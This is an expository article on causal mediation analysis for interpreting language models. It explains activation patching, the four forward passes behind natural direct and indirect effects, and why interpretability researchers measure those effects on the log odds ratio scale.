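# Total, direct and indirect effects on the log odds ratio scale in causal mediation analysis of neural networks

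## What mediation analysis measures inside a neural network

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable, called the mediator. It developed in epidemiology and statistics, around questions about exposures and diseases, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks. In a neural network, the cause is a change in the input, the outcome is a change in the output, and the mediator is some internal part of the network.

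### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug's action. So the drug can affect recovery through the aspirin and in other ways.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health authority that wants to know whether the drug helps people, given how they use aspirin now, needs the total effect, which compares recovery with and without the drug and lets aspirin use change in response. A manufacturer who is thinking of eliminating the drug's headache side effect wants to know whether the drug would still work, and needs the direct effect. Without drug-induced headaches, patients would take only the aspirin they would have taken anyway, so measuring the direct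 effect means giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the level that patient would have taken without the drug. Pearl gets the indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. Any change in recovery must then come from the extra aspirin.

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's own habits set the aspirin level. In a "controlled" direct effect, the experimenter prescribes one dose for everybody, and the result can differ considerably. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, while the controlled direct effect at some positive dose of aspirin is not zero. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the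 intermediate variables cannot block the direct path.

### From epidemiology to language models

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, set out the problem of separating an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. They defined what they called the "pure" direct effect and showed that the usual practice of statistically adjusting for the intermediate can give biased answers. Pearl used the same definition nine years later under a different name, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*.

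Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, networks that assign probabilities to the next word of a text. In their version of the aspirin example, a neuron replaces the aspirin. The input influences the neuron, which in turn affects the output. They wanted to fill a gap left by existing methods. Some researchers trained small classifiers to detect, say, a grammatical property in a network's internal state, but a property may be detectable there without the network using it. Others tested outputs on carefully built examples, which revealed behaviour without tying it to any part of the network. Intervening on a mediator shows how a part of the network affects its behaviour.

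*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits that work with popularising causal methods in the field, though a few researchers had forced individual neurons on or off some years earlier. The mediators it surveys range from single neurons to whole layers, and include directions in a layer's activity that do not match any single neuron.

A direct effect inside a network is any effect that does not pass through the chosen mediator. If the mediator is one neuron, the direct effect includes any effect that bypasses it through other neurons, so the word "direct" can mislead. The split between direct and indirect effects depends on the choice of mediator, even when the change of input is the same.

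### What happens in a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Most networks in this literature are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in terms of a "residual stream", a view taken from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

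The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feedforward output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head gathers information from the current and earlier positions, in proportions that it computes from the streams, and adds the result at the current position. The feedforward part multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. A second matrix turns these numbers, called neurons, back into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. The activation of a neuron, a head or any other component is its value on a particular input.

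After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

Since the stream is a running sum and the last matrix is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the separate components (leaving aside layer normalization, a rescaling step). The effects of the components generally don't add up in the same way, because a component's contribution depends nonlinearly on what earlier components have added to the stream.

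### Patching

Patching means running the network on one input while setting a component to the value it had on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with three runs:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

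The network recomputes everything downstream of the patched component from the new value. If it outputs "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component matters for producing that output.

The Colosseum prompt is the baseline input, and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the changed input. The third run corresponds to a patient in the aspirin example who doesn't take the drug but gets the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. To measure the direct effect, we run the Eiffel Tower prompt and patch in the component's value from the Colosseum run.

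A patch can only detect differences between its two prompts, so a component that behaves identically on both will show no effect, even if the network's output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps to locate the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the network stores the language, and may leave the recall of the fact unchanged.

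Both of these papers list "causal mediation analysis" as another name for patching, so an author who uses the phrase may have measured one patching effect without trying to divide a total effect into direct and indirect effects.

### Odds and log odds

To speak of the size of an effect one needs a single number for the output. Vig and colleagues compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a short prompt, and then changed the word "nurse" in the prompt to "man". The odds of "he" against "she" are the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With the probabilities that Vig and colleagues give for their worked example, the figures are:

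| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | −1.98 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | 2.57 |

The two probabilities in a row do not sum to 100%, because the network assigns the rest to other words. Log odds of zero mean the two words are equally likely, and swapping "he" and "she" only flips the sign. Changing the prompt moves the log odds by 4.55. This difference is the log odds ratio, and it is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 95.

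The log odds of "he" versus "she" equal the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio.

### Patients and networks

Measuring a drug's direct effect on a patient requires knowing the outcome if the patient took the drug but had the same aspirin intake as without it. That situation never occurs. Each patient gets one treatment at a time, so nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under the other. Vig and colleagues use the usual name for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

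Randomising patients into two groups is enough to estimate the total effect, but not to separate the direct and indirect effects, because the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated is to treat that patient. Robins and Greenland show that even a crossover trial, in which every participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate these effects without special assumptions. Such a trial records each person's outcome on the drug with the aspirin they take while on it, and off the drug with the aspirin they take while off it, but never on the drug with the aspirin they would take while off it. Robins and Richardson describe what an experimenter would have to do to observe that combination: withhold the drug, record the intermediate variable, return the person to the state they were in before the experiment, and then give the drug while holding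 the intermediate at its recorded value. When the outcome is death, a person who dies while the drug is withheld cannot be returned to that earlier state.

Statisticians therefore rely on assumptions. Pearl gives conditions under which data determine the natural direct effect. Roughly, among patients with the same relevant background factors, how a patient would fare on the drug at a given level of aspirin must be unrelated to how much aspirin that patient would take without the drug. This condition relates two situations that no one can observe together in one person. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which an assumption of this kind is false, the resulting estimate is wrong, and no experiment on the variables in the model could reveal the error.

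The procedure is hard to carry out on a person but takes only a few lines of code for a network. Researchers run the baseline input, save the mediator's activation, then run the changed input with the saved value in place. The weights are the same in every run and nothing carries over between runs, so returning to the earlier state takes no extra work. Researchers can compute each counterfactual, whereas in medicine they have to estimate it. The causal diagram is also known for a network. Mueller and colleagues point out that the computation graph itself can serve as the full causal graph. In medicine the diagram is a hypothesis, and an unmeasured common cause of aspirin use and recovery could invalidate the analysis.

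I would not want this advantage to sound larger than it is.

This exactness applies only to one pair of inputs, one mediator and one measure of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results do not extend beyond the kinds of prompt tested, so a claim about prompts in general still requires sampling. A patch can also put the network into a state that ordinary inputs would not produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, lists this as a limitation of patching.

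### Whether the parts add up

In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect, even when every quantity is computed exactly. Pearl showed that they do in linear systems, because changing the input from its baseline and changing it back have equal and opposite effects.

The direct and indirect effects can add up to far less than the total effect. Suppose a drug cures a patient only when taken with aspirin, aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The total effect of the drug is then a full recovery. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is also zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The sum does equal the total if the indirect effect is instead defined as what the treated patient would lose by not taking aspirin, which is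 the whole recovery. But this attributes the whole recovery to the aspirin, even though the drug was just as necessary.

Although transformers are nonlinear, Vig and colleagues found that the total effect in their experiments was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, a result they called surprising. Other researchers cite a 2010 theorem by Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt as support for an exact split on the log odds ratio scale. Can the total effect of a change in input be divided into direct and indirect effects that add up to it, and if so, what would that division mean about the network?

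## Choosing the outcome and the scale: why the log odds ratio

Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect depends partly on the scale used to measure them. The definitions of the effects don't specify a scale, so a researcher can compare outputs by accuracy, probability, odds or log odds. The effect of a prompt change or an attention head can look large on one scale and negligible on another.

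### One edit on four scales

Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raises the probability of "he" from 3.1% to 31.5% and lowers that of "she" from 22.4% to 2.4%.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the network gives the right answer the higher probability. Neither pronoun is right here, but we can still record which one is more probable, using 0 for "she" and 1 for "he". The edit changes this measure from 0 to 1, and it would do so even if it made "he" only slightly more probable than "she".

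The probability of "he" rises by 28.4 percentage points. The probability of "he" minus that of "she" rises by 48.4 points. If the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of "he" rises by 80.8 points, from 12.2% to 92.9%. "Difference in probability" can therefore mean several different measures, and a paper has to say which one it uses.

Vig and colleagues used the proportional change in the odds, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, minus one. For this edit it is 13.125 / 0.1384 − 1, or about 93.8. They print 92.6 because they round both odds before dividing. The log odds ratio is the logarithm of the quotient alone, 4.55.

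Reversing the edit, so that "man" is the baseline and "nurse" the change, gives the right-hand column:

| Measure | nurse → man | man → nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured pronoun | she → he | he → she |
| Change in P(he) | +28.4 points | −28.4 points |
| Proportional change in odds | +93.8 | −0.99 |
| Log odds ratio | +4.55 | −4.55 |

### Symmetry and averages

The proportional change in the odds can't fall below −1, because odds can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. This is why one edit scores 93.8 and its reversal −0.99, and it is hard to tell from the figures alone that the two are related. Putting "she" instead of "he" in the numerator also changes the original edit's score to −0.99. In both cases, the log odds ratio only changes sign. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, took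 the odds ratio from VanderWeele and Vansteelandt and added the logarithm, citing symmetry as the reason.

The lopsided scale matters most for averages. Vig and colleagues divided by the baseline odds because these vary a great deal between sentences. Even with "man" in the prompt, the odds of "he" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4 across their 17 sentence templates. But dividing by very small baseline odds produces very large numbers. Their mean total effect on a set of 169 professions was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the mean was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. The female professions may carry stronger stereotypes, as Vig and colleagues suggest, but means on this scale are sensitive to a few extreme sentences, and the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

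Suppose an edit doubles the odds on nine prompts and multiplies them by 1,000 on a tenth. The mean proportional change is about 101, and 99% of it comes from the extreme prompt. The mean log odds ratio is 1.31, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 3.7. The extreme prompt still contributes about half of that mean, so the logarithm reduces that prompt's influence but doesn't remove it. Vig and colleagues took the logarithm of the total effect when they compared it with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is, and found correlations between 0.35 and 0.45.

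### What accuracy and probability can miss

Accuracy changes only when the model's favoured answer changes. Ban and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested whether language models distinguish between two kinds of verb phrase. Five of their six models gave the same label to every sentence pair, so they scored 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. Unlike these scores, the log odds can separate a model that is insensitive to the difference from one whose label probabilities shift with it, but not enough to change the label.

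The same consideration applies to patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used test called indirect object identification, in which the network must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the network's log odds for the right name over the wrong one average about 3.5, a ratio of 33 to 1. A patch that halved these log odds would leave a ratio of nearly 6 to 1, so the network would still favour the right name. The paper therefore treats the fall in the log odds as a better sign of a patch's success than the share of predictions that flip. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when many components each contribute a little, a yes-or-no measure can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer past the threshold.

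Probabilities change continuously, but the probability scale compresses changes near 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an example in which raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, a large change inside the network. The log odds also rise by 9.22, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01.

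In real experiments, a probability near zero can hide harmful effects because it has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda tested which measures can be used to detect attention heads that work against the right answer. They patched heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean over heads. Without a patch, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 on the altered prompt, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by more than 0.027 to be detected. One of the two known harmful heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, though both were detected using the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head could be detected using probability, though both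 were still detected using the logit difference.

Low starting probabilities are common. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked language models whether actions were morally acceptable and found that the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the test questions. Shi used log odds because shifts in probability on those questions would have been negligible.

### Why softmax drops out

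Because the softmax total S cancels, the log odds of "he" against "she" are

log { [exp(z_he) / S] / [exp(z_she) / S] } = z_he − z_she

where z is a logit. Most patching papers call this quantity the logit difference, and subtracting the two log probabilities gives the same number. The log odds ratio for an edit or a patch is the change in the logit difference.

Like the logits, the logit difference is a sum of contributions from the separate components, apart from layer normalization. Heimersheim and Nanda give this as a reason to regard logit differences as the natural unit for transformers. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it always adds 1 to the log odds of the other name over the repeated one, but its effect on the probability depends on what every other component has done.

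Measuring effects in log odds removes the nonlinearity that softmax would add, but not the nonlinearity of the layers before it, so the separate effects of two patches may still not sum to the effect of applying both.

*Forbidden Facts* defines "log odds" differently, as log [p / (1 − p)], which compares one token with all the others together. This version is not a difference between two logits. With this definition, the edit from "nurse" to "man" changes the log odds of "he" by 2.67 instead of 4.55, because most of the probability belongs to words other than the two pronouns. In medicine the two definitions are equivalent, since a patient either recovers or doesn't. They are also equivalent for a language model if we consider only the cases where the next word is "he" or "she".

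### What the measure costs

An advantage of comparing only two tokens is that a head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head shouldn't count as part of the mechanism that chooses between the two names. The disadvantage is that the measure leaves out every other word. "He" and "she" together have 25.5% of the probability after "The nurse said that". If the network had given each pronoun a ten-thousandth of its actual probability, before and after the edit, the log odds ratio would still be 4.55, although the network would almost never produce either word.

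Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, puts a formula to this. For small changes in the logits, the change in the whole predicted distribution is approximately

½ × the sum over all pairs of tokens of p₁ p₂ × (change in their log odds)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two tokens in a pair. The formula approximates the left-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A given shift in log odds changes the distribution a lot when both tokens are likely, as "cup" and "glass" might be after "She poured the milk into the", and hardly at all when both are unlikely. The log odds ratio alone doesn't show which case applies, so it makes sense to report the probabilities with it.

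Even for likely answers, it is hard to tell from a change in log odds how much a model's behaviour will change. Shi moved a model's internal state along a direction associated with the framing of moral questions. On the two groups of questions framed in terms of rules, the log odds shifted by 2.0 and 2.9 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 8 and 18, but accuracy over the whole test set rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. A model that always gives its more likely answer won't behave differently until the log odds cross zero. If a model samples its answers, smaller shifts will change how often it gives each one, but hardly at all when one answer is already near certain.

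A patch can also raise the log odds by damaging the network. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the unpatched network often gives high probability to the wrong answer, so anything that makes its output more uniform will reduce that preference. In the nurse prompt, the log odds are −1.98, so a patch that scrambled the network until "he" and "she" were equally likely would raise them by 1.98. That is 43% of the total effect of 4.55, even though the patch carried no information about gender. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the patch made the answer it favours more likely or only made the other less likely.

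### More than two answers

Ban and colleagues worked with a task that has three labels. Given two sentences, the model decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Odds need two sides, so they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". With z1, z2 and z3 for the logits of neutral, contradiction and entailment, the log odds of non-entailment are

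log [exp(z1) + exp(z2)] − z3

The softmax total still cancels, and these are still exact log odds. But they are not a plain logit difference, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms.

Suppose the logits are 2 for neutral, 0 for contradiction and 1 for entailment, so the log odds of the merged neutral and contradiction labels against entailment are 1.13. Raising the neutral logit by 1 increases the log odds by 0.92, while raising the contradiction logit by 1 increases them by only 0.19. For small changes, the effect of each of these logits is proportional to its label's share of the merged probability, here 88% for neutral and 12% for contradiction. A component's contribution to the outcome therefore depends on what the other components contribute, even in the last step from logits to log odds.

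The same thing happens when several tokens express one answer. Shi adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for four negative answers, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Shi calls the result a logit difference, but it has the merged form. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the logits of words for living things and subtracts the average for inanimate ones. This keeps the last step linear, but it gives a word that would make no sense in the sentence as much weight as a likely one, so the study also tried averaging only the highest-scoring words. It kept the full average, which was stable across models and avoided the compression seen with probabilities.

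*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used questions with four options and compared the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four. This comparison shows when a patch works by lowering the logits of the wrong options, which the right answer's logit alone would not show. Each of these outcomes is reasonable, but effects measured with one are not comparable with effects measured with another.

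### Log odds ratios in CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used the log odds ratio to compare methods for finding where a network represents a grammatical feature. Their benchmark has 29 tasks built from pairs of sentences. In one, the baseline input is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the changed input is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They run the network on the baseline and patch in part of an activation from the changed input. For this pair, the score is

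log { [P(is) / P(are)] × [P\*(are) / P\*(is)] }

where P is the probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. This equals the log odds of "are" after the patch minus the log odds of "are" before it. A score of zero means that the patch had no effect on the choice.

The patch replaces the activation only along a single direction and leaves the rest at its baseline value. The methods differ in how they choose the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains it to make the network give the changed answer. A linear probe takes it from a classifier trained to recognise the feature, and difference in means subtracts the average activation for one kind of sentence from that for the other. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the position in the sentence where the patch had the largest average effect, and then averaged over layers and tasks. Some of the scores for the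 Pythia family of models are:

| Method | 14 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion | Selectivity at 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A score of 3.42 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 31, and 9.95 to multiplying them by about 21,000. Much of DAS's advantage over the probe on this score seems to come from its ability to find a direction that forces whatever output it is trained to produce. Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise with arbitrary answers, "dog" and "give" in place of the grammatical ones, and subtracted the resulting effect from the original score. On this corrected score, shown in the selectivity column, the probe does better than DAS in the largest model.

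These scores measure the effect of a patch while the input stays at baseline, so they describe only an indirect effect. They also have no upper limit, and a patch can move the log odds more than changing the input would. To express a score as a share of the total effect, one would need to measure the total effect on the same prompts.

### Does the choice change the findings?

Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures, including the difference in rescaled probabilities, and reported the same broad patterns. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured indirect effects as relative changes in probability and reached the same conclusions with differences in log probability. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure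 of similarity between internal states on one instruction-following task, and found that both identified nearly the same heads and neurons.

Zhang and Nanda found larger disagreements between measures when they patched feedforward layers in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, patching at the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of patching at its middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which position mattered more. Any sensible measure may be enough for finding the few strongest components. The choice matters more when comparing the sizes of effects, which any division into direct and indirect parts requires.

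KL divergence uses the whole output and needs no chosen pair of answers. Zhang and Nanda call it reasonable for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a patch favours "he" or "she". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether KL divergence correctly ranks pairs of equal-sized candidate circuits, judged by their behaviour on new inputs. It ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method that had produced the circuits. This is a reason not to rely on KL divergence alone, but it is not by itself evidence for the logit difference.

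Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the network has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Recent practice largely follows this advice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the logit difference as standard in patching, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses it by default in its experiments. Other papers still measure indirect effects in log probability (*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, 2026) or in plain probability (*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, 2025).

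Several papers report a probability measure alongside the logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) does so partly because logit scales differ between models, which makes probabilities easier to compare. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference in probability for prompts where other words receive much of the probability. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the logit difference to track how the preference for the right count builds up through the layers, and a gap in probability to show how far the final output moves towards a wrong count.

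Many of these studies also divide a patch's effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. This score is easy to read, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that such scores become extreme when a prompt's total effect is close to zero. The undivided log odds ratio avoids that problem and is the right version for testing whether a direct and an indirect effect sum to the total.

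## Running the four forward passes and defining the effects

Testing whether a direct and an indirect effect add up to the total effect requires four log odds for each pair of inputs and each mediator. Two come from ordinary runs of the network and two from patched runs.

### The procedure

1. Choose two inputs and decide which is the baseline (0) and which is the changed input (1). In the running example they are "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
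2. Choose the mediator and the outcome. The mediator might be a neuron, an attention head or a group of either. The outcome here is the log odds of "he" against "she" as the next word.
3. Run the network on the baseline input. Save the mediator's value and record the log odds as L00.
4. Run the network on the changed input. Save the mediator's value and record the log odds as L11.
5. Run the changed input again, but overwrite the mediator with its value from step 3. Record L10.
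6. Run the baseline input again, but overwrite the mediator with its value from step 4. Record L01.

In each label, the first digit identifies the input and the second identifies the input that supplied the mediator's value. In the aspirin example, L10 corresponds to taking the drug without the extra aspirin, and L01 to taking the extra aspirin without the drug.

A transformer computes each neuron's value separately at every token, so choosing a neuron also means choosing the positions at which to patch it. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the profession word and kept only professions that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. Ban and colleagues patched each neuron at all positions at once, which takes less computation than testing the positions separately. These are different mediators, so their indirect effects may differ.

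If the mediator is a group of components in several layers, the patch has to overwrite all of them in the same run. Patching the earlier layers will usually make a later component compute a value that occurred in neither ordinary run, and the patch has to replace that value too.

The replacement value must come from one of the two inputs. Some researchers instead use zero, or an average over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of indirect object identification. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that no input produces such an average. A run that uses the average therefore gives neither L10 nor L01.

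The two ordinary runs are the same for every mediator, and each mediator adds two patched runs. Testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time therefore takes 290 runs per pair of inputs.

### Five effects from four numbers

For the nurse prompt, L00 and L11 come from the probabilities Vig and colleagues give. The two patched values are invented for illustration.

| | Mediator at its "nurse" value | Mediator at its "man" value |
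|---|---|---|
| Input "The nurse said that" | L00 = −1.98 | L01 = −1.20 (invented) |
| Input "The man said that" | L10 = 1.00 (invented) | L11 = 2.57 |

Each effect is a difference between two cells:

| Effect | Definition | Value | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | L11 − L00 | 4.55 | Input and mediator | Neither |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | L10 − L00 | 2.98 | Input | Mediator, at its baseline value |
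| Total direct effect (TDE) | L11 − L01 | 3.77 | Input | Mediator, at its changed value |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | L01 − L00 | 0.78 | Mediator | Input, at baseline |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | L11 − L10 | 1.57 | Mediator | Input, as changed |

A direct effect is the effect of changing the input while holding the mediator fixed, and an indirect effect is the effect of changing the mediator while holding the input fixed. Either effect is "pure" when the fixed variable has its baseline value and "total" when it has its changed value.

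The TIE is the part of the shift towards "he" that disappears when we return the mediator to its "nurse" value while keeping "man" in the input. In this example, returning the mediator to that value divides the odds of "he" by 4.8. The PIE is the shift towards "he" when we keep "nurse" in the input and change only the mediator, setting it to its "man" value. This change multiplies the odds by only 2.2.

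### Two exact splits

In the grid of log odds, the total effect is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells. One can get from one to the other by going down and then across, or across and then down. The steps along either route must add up to the whole difference:

PDE + TIE = (L10 − L00) + (L11 − L10) = L11 − L00 = TE

TDE + PIE = (L11 − L01) + (L01 − L00) = L11 − L00 = TE

In the example, 2.98 + 1.57 and 3.77 + 0.78 both equal 4.55.

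The proof holds for any network, however nonlinear. L10 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels in the sum. If a coding error had recorded L10 as 7, the direct effect would be 8.98 and the indirect effect −4.43, which still add up to 4.55. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the code is correct or that the mediator matters.

Pearl pairs the two effects that start from the baseline, the PDE and the PIE, and Vig and colleagues do the same. In the grid, these are two steps out of the same corner, so they don't form a route to the opposite one. Their sum misses the total effect by

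TE − (PDE + PIE) = L11 − L10 − L01 + L00 = INT

where INT is the interaction, a measure of how far the mediator's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the example the sum is 3.76, which is 0.79 short. Pairing the TDE with the TIE gives 5.34, which is 0.79 too much.

The same four numbers also fit a formula that Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use for averages over a population:

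L(x, m) = L00 + PDE × x + PIE × m + INT × x × m

Here x and m are each 0 or 1. Setting both to 1 gives a total effect of PDE + PIE + INT. Since TIE = PIE + INT and TDE = PDE + INT, the total effect splits exactly into either PDE + TIE or TDE + PIE, depending on whether we count the interaction in the indirect or the direct effect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, check all four ways of pairing a direct with an indirect effect and find that only these two give the total. They call the choice between them somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. It can still greatly change the mediator's share of the total effect, which in the example is 35% using the TIE and 17% using the PIE.

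The drug that works only with aspirin is an extreme case. If we score recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0, the PDE and PIE are both 0, while the TDE and TIE are both 1. Adding the TDE to the TIE therefore counts the recovery twice. We attribute the whole recovery to the aspirin if we use PDE + TIE, and to the drug if we use TDE + PIE.

### The logarithm does not make the split exact

The cancellation works for any numerical outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt make the same point about natural effects in general: they combine to give the total on any scale, even when there are interactions or nonlinearities. To see this in the example, we can convert the four log odds into odds, or into the probability of "he" when "he" and "she" are the only options, and take the same differences:

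| Scale | PDE | TIE | TDE | PIE | TE | TIE as a share of TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 2.98 | 1.57 | 3.77 | 0.78 | 4.55 | 35% |
| Odds | 2.58 | 10.35 | 12.76 | 0.16 | 12.93 | 80% |
| Probability (percentage points) | 61.0 | 19.8 | 69.7 | 11.0 | 80.8 | 24% |

Both splits are exact in every row, apart from rounding in the last digit, but the relative sizes of the parts depend on the scale. Moving the mediator to its "man" value, with "man" already in the prompt, raises the odds from 2.7 to 13.1, which is most of the total change in odds. It also raises the probability from 73% to 93%, which is a much smaller share of the total change in probability. The reasons for preferring log odds, such as their symmetry and close connection to the logits, still apply, but a researcher who prefers probabilities can also split the total effect exactly.

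It is easy to give the logarithm too much credit, because Ban and colleagues changed two things at once. Vig and colleagues had measured the proportional change in the odds and used the PIE. Ban and colleagues used the log odds ratio and the TIE. They cite VanderWeele and Vansteelandt for the exact split on the log odds ratio scale, though they also note that using the PIE gives up the guarantee for nonlinear models. (The 2010 result concerns odds in a population, where the same cancellation takes place.)

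The split is exact because of the new pairing, not the new scale. If we use log odds but keep the old pairing, the parts add up to 3.76 instead of the total effect of 4.55. If we use the new pairing but keep the old scale, which divides every difference in odds by the baseline odds of 0.138, the PDE is 18.7 and the TIE is 74.9, and they add up to the total effect of 93.6.

Some care is needed with ratios. On the odds scale, the log identity becomes a product:

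odds ratio for TE = odds ratio for PDE × odds ratio for TIE

In the example, 94.6 = 19.7 × 4.8. Steen and Vansteelandt give the corresponding product for risk ratios, which compare probabilities instead of odds. Proportional changes don't add up when they are measured from different starting values. Changing the input while the mediator stays at baseline raises the odds by 18.7 times their starting value, and changing the mediator then raises them by 3.8 times their new value. These add up to 22.5, far below the total increase of 93.6 times the starting value. The effects add up exactly only if they are differences between outcomes on a single scale, or if all the differences are divided by the same number.

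### Composition, and how to test the code

The proof contains an assumption that the notation hides. In the total effect, L11 is the result of an ordinary run on the changed input. In the TIE, it is the result of running the changed input with the mediator set to its changed value. Using one number for both assumes that setting a component to the value it already has makes no difference. Steen and Vansteelandt call this assumption composition and write it as

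Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a)

where Y is the outcome, a is the treatment and M(a) is the mediator's value under that treatment.

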